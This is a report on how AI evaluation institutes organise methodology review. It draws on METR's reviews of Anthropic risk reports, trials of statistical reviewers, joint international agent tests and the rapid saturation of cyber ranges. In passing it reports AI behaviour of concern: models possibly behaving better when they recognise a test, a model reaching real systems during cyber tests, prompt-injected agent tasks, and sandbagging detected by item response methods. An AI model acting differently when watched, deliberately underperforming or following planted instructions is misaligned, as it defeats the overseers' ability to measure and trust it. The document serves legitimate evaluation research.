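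METR's earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was particularly worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

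In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

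Any careful colleague could find the miscounted answer. The other objections required someone who knew how such surveys go wrong, and METR had already researched that.

A review in November came closer to disputing a conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access this time, including to extensive non-public data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

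An outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models got into real computer systems during cyber tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. People tend to check their records when someone else is about to read them, though reassembling the files for another reason might have had the same effect.

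Some of this carries over to a methodology unit, but probably not all of it. METR is a separate organisation, whereas an institute's methodologists share a director with the people they review. Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that its models are safe. An institute has less reason to favour that conclusion, so its drafts may contain fewer faults of this kind. When judging Anthropic's reasoning for its March review, METR (2026) also drew on its own measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, and on early results from unreleased tests. A methodology unit that runs no experiments would lack this independent check.

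### A randomised trial at a medical journal

The strongest evidence about adding a methodologist comes from a medical trial, because it assigned the methodologist at random. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) describes the trial, which took place at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish weekly. Between May 2004 and March 2005, the journal received 327 research manuscripts and selected 131 for review. The researchers randomised 129 of them and analysed 115.

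Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers, as usual. A random half also went to a statistical reviewer from a pool of 39. For a separately chosen random half, the journal suggested that the clinical reviewers use a checklist of what a good paper should report. This made four groups, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each addition from the same manuscripts.

Two evaluators scored the first and final versions of each manuscript without knowing which group it belonged to. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, so total scores could range from 36 to 180. The average manuscript began at 84.5. Manuscripts without a statistical reviewer gained about 4.6 points during review and revision, and those with one gained about 10. Cobo and colleagues estimated that adding a statistician raised scores by 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 6.7. They estimated that suggesting the checklist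 added only 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero.

Having a statistician has a real but modest effect. The average item rose from about 2.3 to 2.6 out of 5, which adds slightly more to the total score than raising a single item from the worst mark to the best.

The results for individual items matter more to an AI institute than the total. Statistical review significantly improved ten items, with the largest gains in quantitative methods, clear reporting and study design. Those ten did not include the items on stating limitations, generalising, or the strength and tone of the conclusions. The trial therefore does not clearly show that statistical reviewers stop authors from claiming too much, though with 115 papers it could have missed a small effect on any single item.

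The blinding was also imperfect. When the evaluators guessed whether a statistician had reviewed a paper, they were right 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. The interval, from 49% to 72%, just includes 50%. Both evaluators, one of them Cobo, were co-authors of the study, so they knew what the trial was meant to test. This probably doesn't account for the whole effect, but could have made it look larger.

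Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, searched for all randomised trials of ways to improve peer review in medicine. They found only one other trial of statistical reviewers, which lost almost half of its 82 manuscripts before the analysis. The two trials combined showed an improvement of 0.58 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.98, so the true effect could be small or very large. All the evidence comes from one journal in one country.

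Bruce and colleagues also found that training reviewers did not improve their reviews, based on five trials, and that checklists did not improve the final papers. These findings are a reason to doubt that an institute could avoid the cost of methodologists just by sending its domain teams on a course or giving them a good guide, although the training was mostly brief and the journals did little to make anyone use the checklists.

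The most important limit on the analogy is that the scale assesses how well a paper describes the research, not how good the research is, a distinction Bruce and colleagues point out. A clear account of a badly designed test would score well, but an AI institute cares more about whether the result is right.

AISI's methodologists should have one advantage over the journal's reviewers, because they can object to a plan before the first run. The reviewers saw each study only after it was finished, too late to change how the researchers had collected the data. But the methodologists may improve the work less, because AISI's domain teams include machine learning researchers who already know a good deal of statistics and so probably have less to gain than the clinicians at *Medicina Clínica* did.

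Evidence from medicine may also be relevant to embedded methodologists. Held, Steigmiller and colleagues (2020), in *Is reporting quality in medical publications associated with biostatisticians as co-authors?*, set out a plan to compare papers co-authored by a statistician from their Zurich centre with papers that were not. Such a study can show an association, but careful researchers may be more likely to invite a statistician, and their papers might have been better anyway.

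### The audit office that closed its methodology division

The closest historical parallel in government is the Program Evaluation and Methodology Division of the US General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO created the division in 1980 as the Institute for Program Evaluation and renamed it in 1983. Eleanor Chelimsky led it until 1994.

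Besides reviewing, the division carried out large evaluations for congressional committees, often checking whether another agency's evidence supported its claims. In 1986, for example, it examined the Pentagon's tests of the Bigeye chemical bomb and reported that they had left important technical questions unresolved. It also wrote methodology guides for the rest of the office. The GAO issued a revised edition of one of these, *Designing Evaluations*, in 2012, many years after the division closed.

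The GAO closed the division in 1996, after Congress cut the agency's budget by about a quarter over two years. The division's staff moved to other parts of the agency or left. The cuts forced the GAO to close something, and it may have chosen this division partly because a team without a subject of its own has few outside defenders. A congressional committee on defence will fight to keep the auditors who cover defence, but no committee is responsible for methodology.

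The GAO was cutting staff everywhere, so the closure is poor evidence that the division had failed. Some years later, the office again brought methodologists together in a central team, Applied Research and Methods, which supports projects across the organisation. This suggests the GAO still saw a need for shared expertise, though it chose a team that mainly helps colleagues rather than producing its own reports.

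For AI institutes, the GAO's history is more useful as a warning that methodology units can be cut than as evidence about whether they improve evaluations. Nobody ran a randomised comparison of GAO reports or published error rates from before and after 1996. The GAO also worked at a very different pace, with evaluations that could take a year or more. But an institute facing cuts will find its methodologists easier to give up than its biologists, because ministers will notice immediately if nobody is testing for biological risks, while a decline in the quality of the remaining tests could go unnoticed for years.

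### The statisticians at NIST

The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, set up a Statistical Engineering Laboratory in 1947 under the statistician Churchill Eisenhart. Later called the Statistical Engineering Division, it has lasted far longer than the GAO's group. Its statisticians have mostly worked with the bureau's physicists, chemists and engineers on experiments, but have stayed in a statistical group with its own head. This arrangement gave them colleagues who could check their work and careers that did not depend on pleasing any one researcher they worked with.

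Under this arrangement, many certificates for NIST reference materials (samples of known composition that laboratories use to calibrate their instruments) name the statistician who advised on the measurement. An AI institute could easily do the same by naming a methodologist on each report. This would tell readers that someone had reviewed the analysis, and it would give the methodologist a reason to review it carefully. The medical trials offer slight support for the idea. Bruce and colleagues found that reviewers wrote slightly better reviews (by 0.14 standard deviations) when they knew that others would learn their names.

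The group also helped to fix the US draft lottery. In December 1969, the government drew birthdays from a container to decide the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. Officials had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them badly. Men born in December received an average draft number of about 122, when a fair draw would have given about 184, and lower numbers meant an earlier call-up. For the next lottery, in July 1970, the bureau's statisticians designed a procedure that used random permutations prepared in advance, which two of them, Joan Rosenblatt and James Filliben, described in *Science* in 1971. The officials who ran the first draw presumably thought that they had mixed the capsules well enough, which a statistician would have been much less willing to assume.

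NIST's experience shows that a separate group of statisticians can work closely with subject specialists for decades, but not how much worse the measurements would have been if each laboratory had hired its own statistician. NIST's measurements are also easier to check than AI tests. A reference material stays the same long enough for several laboratories to measure it by different methods and compare results, whereas an AI developer may replace its model before a second team finishes testing it.

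### The case against a separate unit

One objection is that a methodologist may only repeat what others have said, since research directors and external advisers at AISI already comment on plans and draft reports. The repetition is less wasteful if different reviewers notice different faults. Anthropic published its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with both an internal review by two colleagues and an independent review by METR.

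An institute can measure the overlap itself. Suppose a research director finds 12 errors in a set of reports and a methodologist, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The methodologist found half of the errors the director found, which suggests that the methodologist finds about half of all errors. The total would then be about 20, of which the two reviewers found 16 and missed about 4. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. It tends to underestimate the total here, because some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. If the methodologist rarely found errors the director had missed, the institute would have good reason to stop paying for a second review.

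Delay is a more serious problem. Quality checks and reporting can add about a week to even AISI's lightest tests, and outside reviews can take far longer. METR published its November review 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered, and Anthropic had released several newer models by then. Even a rigorous warning is of limited use if it arrives after the next model is released. Reviewing the plan early would avoid much of the delay, and an institute could set a deadline for comments on the report. It should also let a domain team send an urgent warning immediately, marked as unreviewed.

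Colleagues may also ignore a methodologist's advice. A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors respond to the statistical reviewer, which may explain part of the effect that Cobo and colleagues found. AISI has not announced a similar rule. METR's experience is more encouraging, because Anthropic revised both its sabotage report and its February risk report during the reviews. But METR published its criticisms, and Anthropic would have looked careless leaving a miscounted answer in place, whereas a methodologist inside an institute usually objects in private. The institute could create some of the same pressure by publishing each year how many serious objections its methodologists raised and how many led to changes.

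The hardest objection to answer is that domain teams may stop feeling responsible for quality once another team has the job. A cyber specialist who is behind schedule may leave a doubtful task in the test, assuming the reviewers will catch it, while the reviewers assume the specialist has checked it. At worst, the test is checked less carefully than if the specialist alone were responsible. There seems to be no good evidence on how often this happens in AI testing, but it is plausible.

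An institute can reduce the danger by making the domain team sign a statement that its tasks work and its claims follow from the data before a methodologist sees the report. It can also review only some reports in depth, chosen at random, so that every team has to assume its work might be checked. A unit of six people could not review everything thoroughly anyway, and random selection would give the institute most of what it needs for a proper experiment.

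### A trial that an institute could run

To test whether a methodology unit improves evaluations, an institute could put every report through its ordinary checks and also send a random half to the unit. Outside experts would then read the final reports, without knowing which ones the unit had reviewed, and count the errors. They would need a definition of a serious flaw, such as an error that would change the main conclusion or the advice to ministers. They would also need the test transcripts, because a report can look excellent even if the test it describes was faulty.

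The control group in the Spanish trial was essential. Manuscripts without a statistical reviewer still gained about 4.6 points because clinical reviewers commented and authors revised. If Cobo and colleagues had only compared the first and final versions of papers that a statistician reviewed, they would have estimated the statistician's effect at about twice its true size.

Suppose that 40% of reports now contain a serious flaw and that the unit's review would halve this to 20%. The 40% is only an assumption, because no institute has published its rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

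*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² / 0.2² = 81.1

reports, which rounds up to 82, or 164 in total. The 0.3 is the average of the two rates. If review reduced the share of flawed reports only to 30%, the institute would need about 356 in each group.

AISI tested more than 30 models in the 32 months to July 2026, or about 11 a year. With one report per model, the trial would take about 15 years. If AISI writes a separate report for each of six risk areas, it produces about 66 a year, and the trial would take two and a half years. Even at that rate, detecting the smaller improvement would take almost 11 years, and by then the models and methods would be very different from today's.

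Counting the errors in each report would require fewer reports than classifying each one as flawed or sound, because a count distinguishes a report with five errors from a report with one. If the average fell from three errors to two and errors occurred independently, 40 reports per group would be enough. Errors probably cluster in the worst reports, and if that doubled the variance, each group would need about 79. The experts could also score each draft before the methodologists see it, as Cobo and colleagues did, and the analysis could then allow for reports that were bad from the start. If draft and final scores correlated at 0.7, this would roughly halve the number needed, to about 80 reports in all, or a little over a year of work at 66 a year.

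The same methodologists would also talk to the same domain teams throughout the trial. A team that learns from one review will write a better report next time, even if that report falls in the control group, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit of review. It would also test only the unit's reviewing. New statistical tools and written guidance improve reports in both groups, so the comparison would miss their value.

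Some people will object to withholding review from a report about a dangerous model. To address this, the institute could give the experts a copy of each control report after the ordinary checks, then send the report to the methodologists before it goes to ministers. Every report would then get a review, but this would remove the unpredictability that keeps domain teams careful, and it would take the unit twice as much time.

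Small trials of this kind are practical. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open*. A researcher who specialised in reporting standards gave half of them an extra check. An institute would find it harder to recruit judges, because they would need security clearance, knowledge of AI testing and no connection with the reports. Partner institutes and national laboratories are the most likely places to find them.

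A quicker experiment would use old reports with known faults. In one of the trials that Bruce and colleagues reviewed, a medical journal sent a fabricated paper containing deliberate errors to several hundred reviewers and received 418 reviews. An institute could plant faults in a few finished evaluations, such as an unsolvable task, an autograder that is too generous and a conclusion that goes beyond the data, and give them to methodologists and to members of other domain teams. If the methodologists found seven faults in ten and the others found six, it would be hard to justify a separate unit by its reviewing, but if the others found only three, that would be a good argument for keeping it. The exercise would take weeks instead of years and needs no access to an unreleased model, though people who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

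## Shared methods between countries

A small institute may have only one methodologist or none, which is too few to run experiments on, but it can borrow tests, software and written guidance from larger institutes. Joint work since 2024 suggests that borrowing is enough for running standard tests but less adequate for judging whether a result is right, especially in a language that the lending institute's staff can't read.

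### A network without powers

Much of this borrowing goes through the international network that ten members set up in November 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the US commerce secretary launched the network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The founding statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and only suggested what members "may" do together, such as coordinating research or developing tests.

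The network appears to have no power to obtain a model, order a test or make a member adopt a method. The United States did not take part in the 2025 exercise on testing agents, but it hosted a network meeting in San Diego that December.

The network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, it now concentrates on the science behind evaluations, with the UK coordinating in 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence" among American aims in the network. The focus on evaluation science probably makes agreement easier, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree to report margins of error. Even if they agree on how to measure a dangerous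 ability, they still have to decide what score should worry them.

### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, mainly to compare methods. In the second, in February 2025, Singapore ran two open models on over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the autograder and human reviewers disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the languages, including Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

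The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and the first to concentrate on agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe two strands, which divided the work as follows:

| Member | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the strand and ran the main tests | |
| UK | | Led the strand and ran tests |
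| Australia | Checked English labels, added measures | Ran tests, analysed transcripts |
| EU AI Office | | Ran tests, analysed transcripts |
| France | Contributed tasks, ran its own variations | |
| South Korea | Checked English labels, ran its own variations | Analysed transcripts |
| Kenya | Wrote ten new tasks | Analysed transcripts |
| Canada | Translated and labelled Farsi | Analysed transcripts |
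| Japan | Checked English labels, translated and labelled Japanese | |

For the first strand, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller with published weights. Some tasks asked for something harmful, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were harmless requests that were easy to handle unsafely. The tools were simulated, so an agent that sent stolen data did no damage. An agent passed a task if it behaved safely.

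Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. These figures come from a single run per task, and translation added noise. For example, a tool could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool.

The Farsi results show why local knowledge matters. In tests for leaks of sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian analysts read the transcripts and concluded that the agents were worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, and that their tools failed more often. A tester who had only the pass rates could easily have mistaken this for better safety. The analysts expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

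The human testers also differed in how readily they marked a run as impossible to assess, and some gave almost every run a pass or a fail. Even the English pass rate for Model A is 57% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's, possibly because the two countries treated such runs differently.

In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). They began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each varied something different. They analysed the results with HiBayES, AISI's hierarchical model. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing one tool had a significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, clearly reduced success for only one of the models.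 The published analysis mostly compares settings rather than institutes, so it provides little evidence of how much two institutes' results would differ on the same test.

### Taking part and testing alone

Adan and colleagues coded each member's documented role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya's role grew from labelling answers to writing fraud and phishing tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method.

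In the agent exercise, the autograders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were therefore among those best placed to notice scoring errors, but they did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

The evidence comes from published documents, which may leave out some of the smaller members' work. Canada is rich, so it may have specialised by choice. But an institute that only translates and labels gets little practice in setting up tests, and it would need that practice if a lead institute stopped helping or had other priorities.

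A small institute can get some of that practice by rerunning part of each borrowed test. It should also have native speakers mark a sample of answers. If they mark 200 answers and disagree with the autograder on 30% of them, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the autograder needs improvement. Both jobs require someone with some methodological training, but not a separate unit.

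UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's institute on testing with limited resources. Evaluators should first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. They can then test in tiers, as UK AISI does.

### The July 2026 guidance

At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presented its first best-practice document. *Best Practice* is meant for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it describes the stages of their work in order. A small institute could use it, for example, if a health ministry asked whether nurses could rely on a model's answers about drug doses.

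The institute first states its objective, here to inform a decision about use in hospitals. It then defines what it will measure. "Medical knowledge" is too broad, so it might choose accuracy on dosing questions and explicitly exclude diagnosis.

Next, it checks validity. A multiple-choice exam may be a poor guide to how a model answers a nurse's own question, because the nurse won't supply four options. The network advises evaluators to read test items by hand, compare the test with similar ones, and check that the questions are neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data. A human score on the same questions would help the ministry interpret the model's score.

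For elicitation experiments, the network recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning prompts and settings, and the other 20–30% for the final test. In the earlier example of 40 tasks, keeping a quarter for the final test would double the margin of error to about 24 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set matters more.

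The institute then runs small batches before the full test and keeps complete records, including the model version and the company that hosts it. Evaluators debug throughout. They should read transcripts for refusals and cheating, and check that the host isn't serving a degraded version of the model. Some hosts compress a model to save money, which can lower its scores. A large gap between the institute's first results and the developer's published ones is a reason to investigate.

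The guidance does not cover how to build new tests. It also excludes agent tests, safeguard tests, assessments by subject experts, studies of how models tend to behave, human uplift studies and open-world evaluations. Much of AISI's work on dangerous abilities is therefore outside its scope. However, the network says many of the practices also apply to agents, and it plans to give them particular attention in its next guidance.

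Interpreting results is also out of scope, and this may be the hardest gap for a small institute to fill. If the model gets 92% of the dosing questions right, someone still has to decide whether the errors in the other 8% are harmless or could cause a fatal overdose.

### NIST's draft and the EU's code

The guidance relies heavily on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft guide to automated benchmark tests. It takes its three design principles from the draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It also refers readers to the draft for detail on choosing benchmarks, scoring answers and writing code. The network mainly adds practical advice for outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation, where it draws on AISI's protocol.

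Building on existing work saved the members a lot of effort and should prevent needless differences between countries' methods. But the document links to the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, so the two documents could become inconsistent if NIST revises the draft. A small institute that follows both should record which versions it used.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, NAAIMES notes, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must be free of serious faults in its own setting, its results must be informative about behaviour outside that setting, and others must be able to get consistent results by repeating it.

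The network mentions the code's rules only in a footnote. Its advice on separate tuning data, realistic prompts and full records would help an evaluator meet them, but following that advice does not guarantee legal compliance. The rules also cover agent tests, for which the network has not yet written guidance.

### Inspect and the spread of errors

The most widely shared tool is probably Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring rule. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, runs any tools and records what happened. Because these parts are separate, an institute can test a new model without rewriting the tasks. AISI also maintains Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests.

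The hacking strand of the 2025 exercise used Inspect, and the UK supplied code to fit the tested models' messages and tool calls to Inspect's format. Among independent testers, Apollo Research adopted Inspect in 2024, and METR has been moving to it from its own software, Vivaria. Their choice is good evidence of Inspect's quality, but these are all experienced organisations, so it doesn't show that small institutes could use it easily. Singapore's open-source Moonshot, which ran the fraud and leakage tests, is an alternative.

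A shared tool saves each institute months of engineering and removes one reason for different results, but it can also give every institute the same wrong answer. Suppose three institutes use their own software, each with a 10% chance of a serious scoring fault. If the faults are independent, all three institutes will have one in only 1 of 1,000 tests, and disagreements between their results will reveal many of the other faults. With shared software, more users may find more bugs and reduce the chance of a serious fault to 2%. But if a fault remains, all three institutes have it, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

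An error in a shared test can affect the results of every institute that uses it. In the 2025 exercise, the instructions for one InterCode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both agents failed another task in all ten attempts, probably because the test environment could not reach a file on the internet. Any institute that used the same copy of these tasks would underestimate its models.

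Written findings can spread errors. The detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues shows that Model E did worse at higher temperatures and that Model F was largely unaffected. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary for a wider audience, repeats the error. This does little harm because the models are anonymous, but a similar error about a named model could mislead a government.

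A shared tool is still the sensible choice for a small institute, which would probably introduce more faults by writing its own. The institute can limit the risk by rerunning a few tasks in a second framework and scoring some answers by hand.

### Two institutes test Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI (unrelated to Singapore's Moonshot tool) released the model. CAISI (2026) reports results from two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws into working attacks. The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

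| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open weights) | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | |
| Flaws that gave full control over what code runs | 0 of 41 | | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models and ahead of GLM-5.2. The evidence that it trails the American models is solid, because the gaps are large on both tests. Its lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench would be weak evidence alone, because the test has only 41 tasks, but Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on the network attack.

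Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access.

CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber ability. This placement is the least certain result because it is based only on ExploitBench, while other models' scores cover more kinds of task. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The institutes acknowledged this narrow basis and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but that can't make up for the missing kinds of task.

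The British and American institutes' joint report gives one set of results, without separating British runs from American ones. Combining their resources probably helped the institutes to publish within a week, but outsiders can't tell from the report whether either institute confirmed the other's findings or how closely their measurements agree.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to test Kimi K3 on its own cyber tasks once the weights were public. Moonshot AI has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but AISI's blog listed no follow-up by late October. Any institute with enough computing power can now run ExploitBench on Kimi K3 without the developer's permission and compare the result with the joint figure of 32%.

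## How a methodology unit keeps up with new models

A capability test is informative only while the best models still fail part of it. In 2026, new models beat several hard tests within months, in one case in less time than specialists had taken to build the test. A methodology unit can respond in several ways, but most of them introduce new errors.

### How long hard tests lasted in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out while playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the foundation verified the score. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its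 Head Gets Dumb*.

Testers call a test saturated when the best models score so high that the scores can no longer be used to distinguish them. Depending on the setup, ARC-AGI-3 either became saturated in eight months or still had about 30 points to go. An institute that ran only the standard version would have underestimated the model and overestimated how long the test would stay useful.

AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks that agents attack, also did not stay unsolved for long. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model), which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A new checkpoint can therefore solve a range without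 a new model release, so testers may have no warning.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

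In this test, the developer's safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the agents more starting access than AISI had intended, so the success rate probably overstates how reliably the models could break in from the intended starting point. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable if all three models had the same extra access.

A setup error is also slow to correct in a test this long. The median solution took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over just four days, from 10 to 13 November.

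### Building time and the moving frontier

AISI's estimates of time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, give a rough idea of how quickly tests become too easy. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

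Other estimates are similar. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which used ten professional security experts, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

If task length doubles every *d* months and a test takes *b* months to build, then during the building the frontier moves by a factor of

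2^(*b*/*d*).

| Doubling time | 2-month build | 5-month build | 8-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5.7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 4.7 months | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it quadruples while a team spends eight months on a test, but grows only by a factor of 1.4 if the test takes two months.

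The same reasoning shows how hard a new test has to be. Suppose its longest tasks are *k* times as long as current models can manage. Models catch up after *d* × log₂*k* months, so the finished test is useful for

*d* × log₂*k* − *b* months.

With *d* = 4 and *k* = 4, a two-month build leaves six useful months of the test, a five-month build leaves three and an eight-month build leaves none. To stay useful for a year after a five-month build, a test would need its longest tasks to be about 19 times as long as those current models can manage.

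That requirement is hard to meet. AISI estimated in June that the best models could usually complete 14-hour tasks when given a large token budget. Nineteen times that is 266 hours, or almost seven weeks of full-time work for an expert. Few institutes could pay several experts to attempt such a task to find out how long it takes.

These figures are only a guide to planning. Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI models and some that take people a long time are easy for them. Progress also comes in jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, which a smooth curve would not have predicted.

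### Tests with a wide range of difficulty

One response is to build a single test with tasks from very easy to very hard, so that several generations of models score somewhere in the middle. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses four levels of difficulty for its narrow cyber tasks, each of which tests a specific skill, so it can compare weak and strong models on one scale. In mid-2026 AISI used these tasks, together with its cyber ranges, to estimate that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones.

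AISI has the least data at the hard end of the scale. Its longest narrow task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Few people have attempted those six, so their lengths are uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, with a limit of just 2.5 million tokens. Such a result gives a lower bound on a model's ability but hardly any information about an upper bound.

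AISI keeps the token limit low partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. The low limit keeps the test usable for longer, but it also changes what the test measures, because a model can improve its score by using tokens more efficiently even if it is no better at hacking when tokens are plentiful.

A wide test also wastes runs, because strong models have to repeat tasks they find trivial. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way around this. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ passes an item of difficulty δ is

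*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A test item provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of passing it. The information is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of passing, so an item with a 95% chance provides about a fifth as much as one with a 50% chance. Testers can therefore start with an item of medium difficulty and choose each later item based on the model's answers so far.

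*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough, which cut the cost by 97–99%. The method could also detect naive sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly without disguising it well, and cases where a company had changed the model behind its interface.

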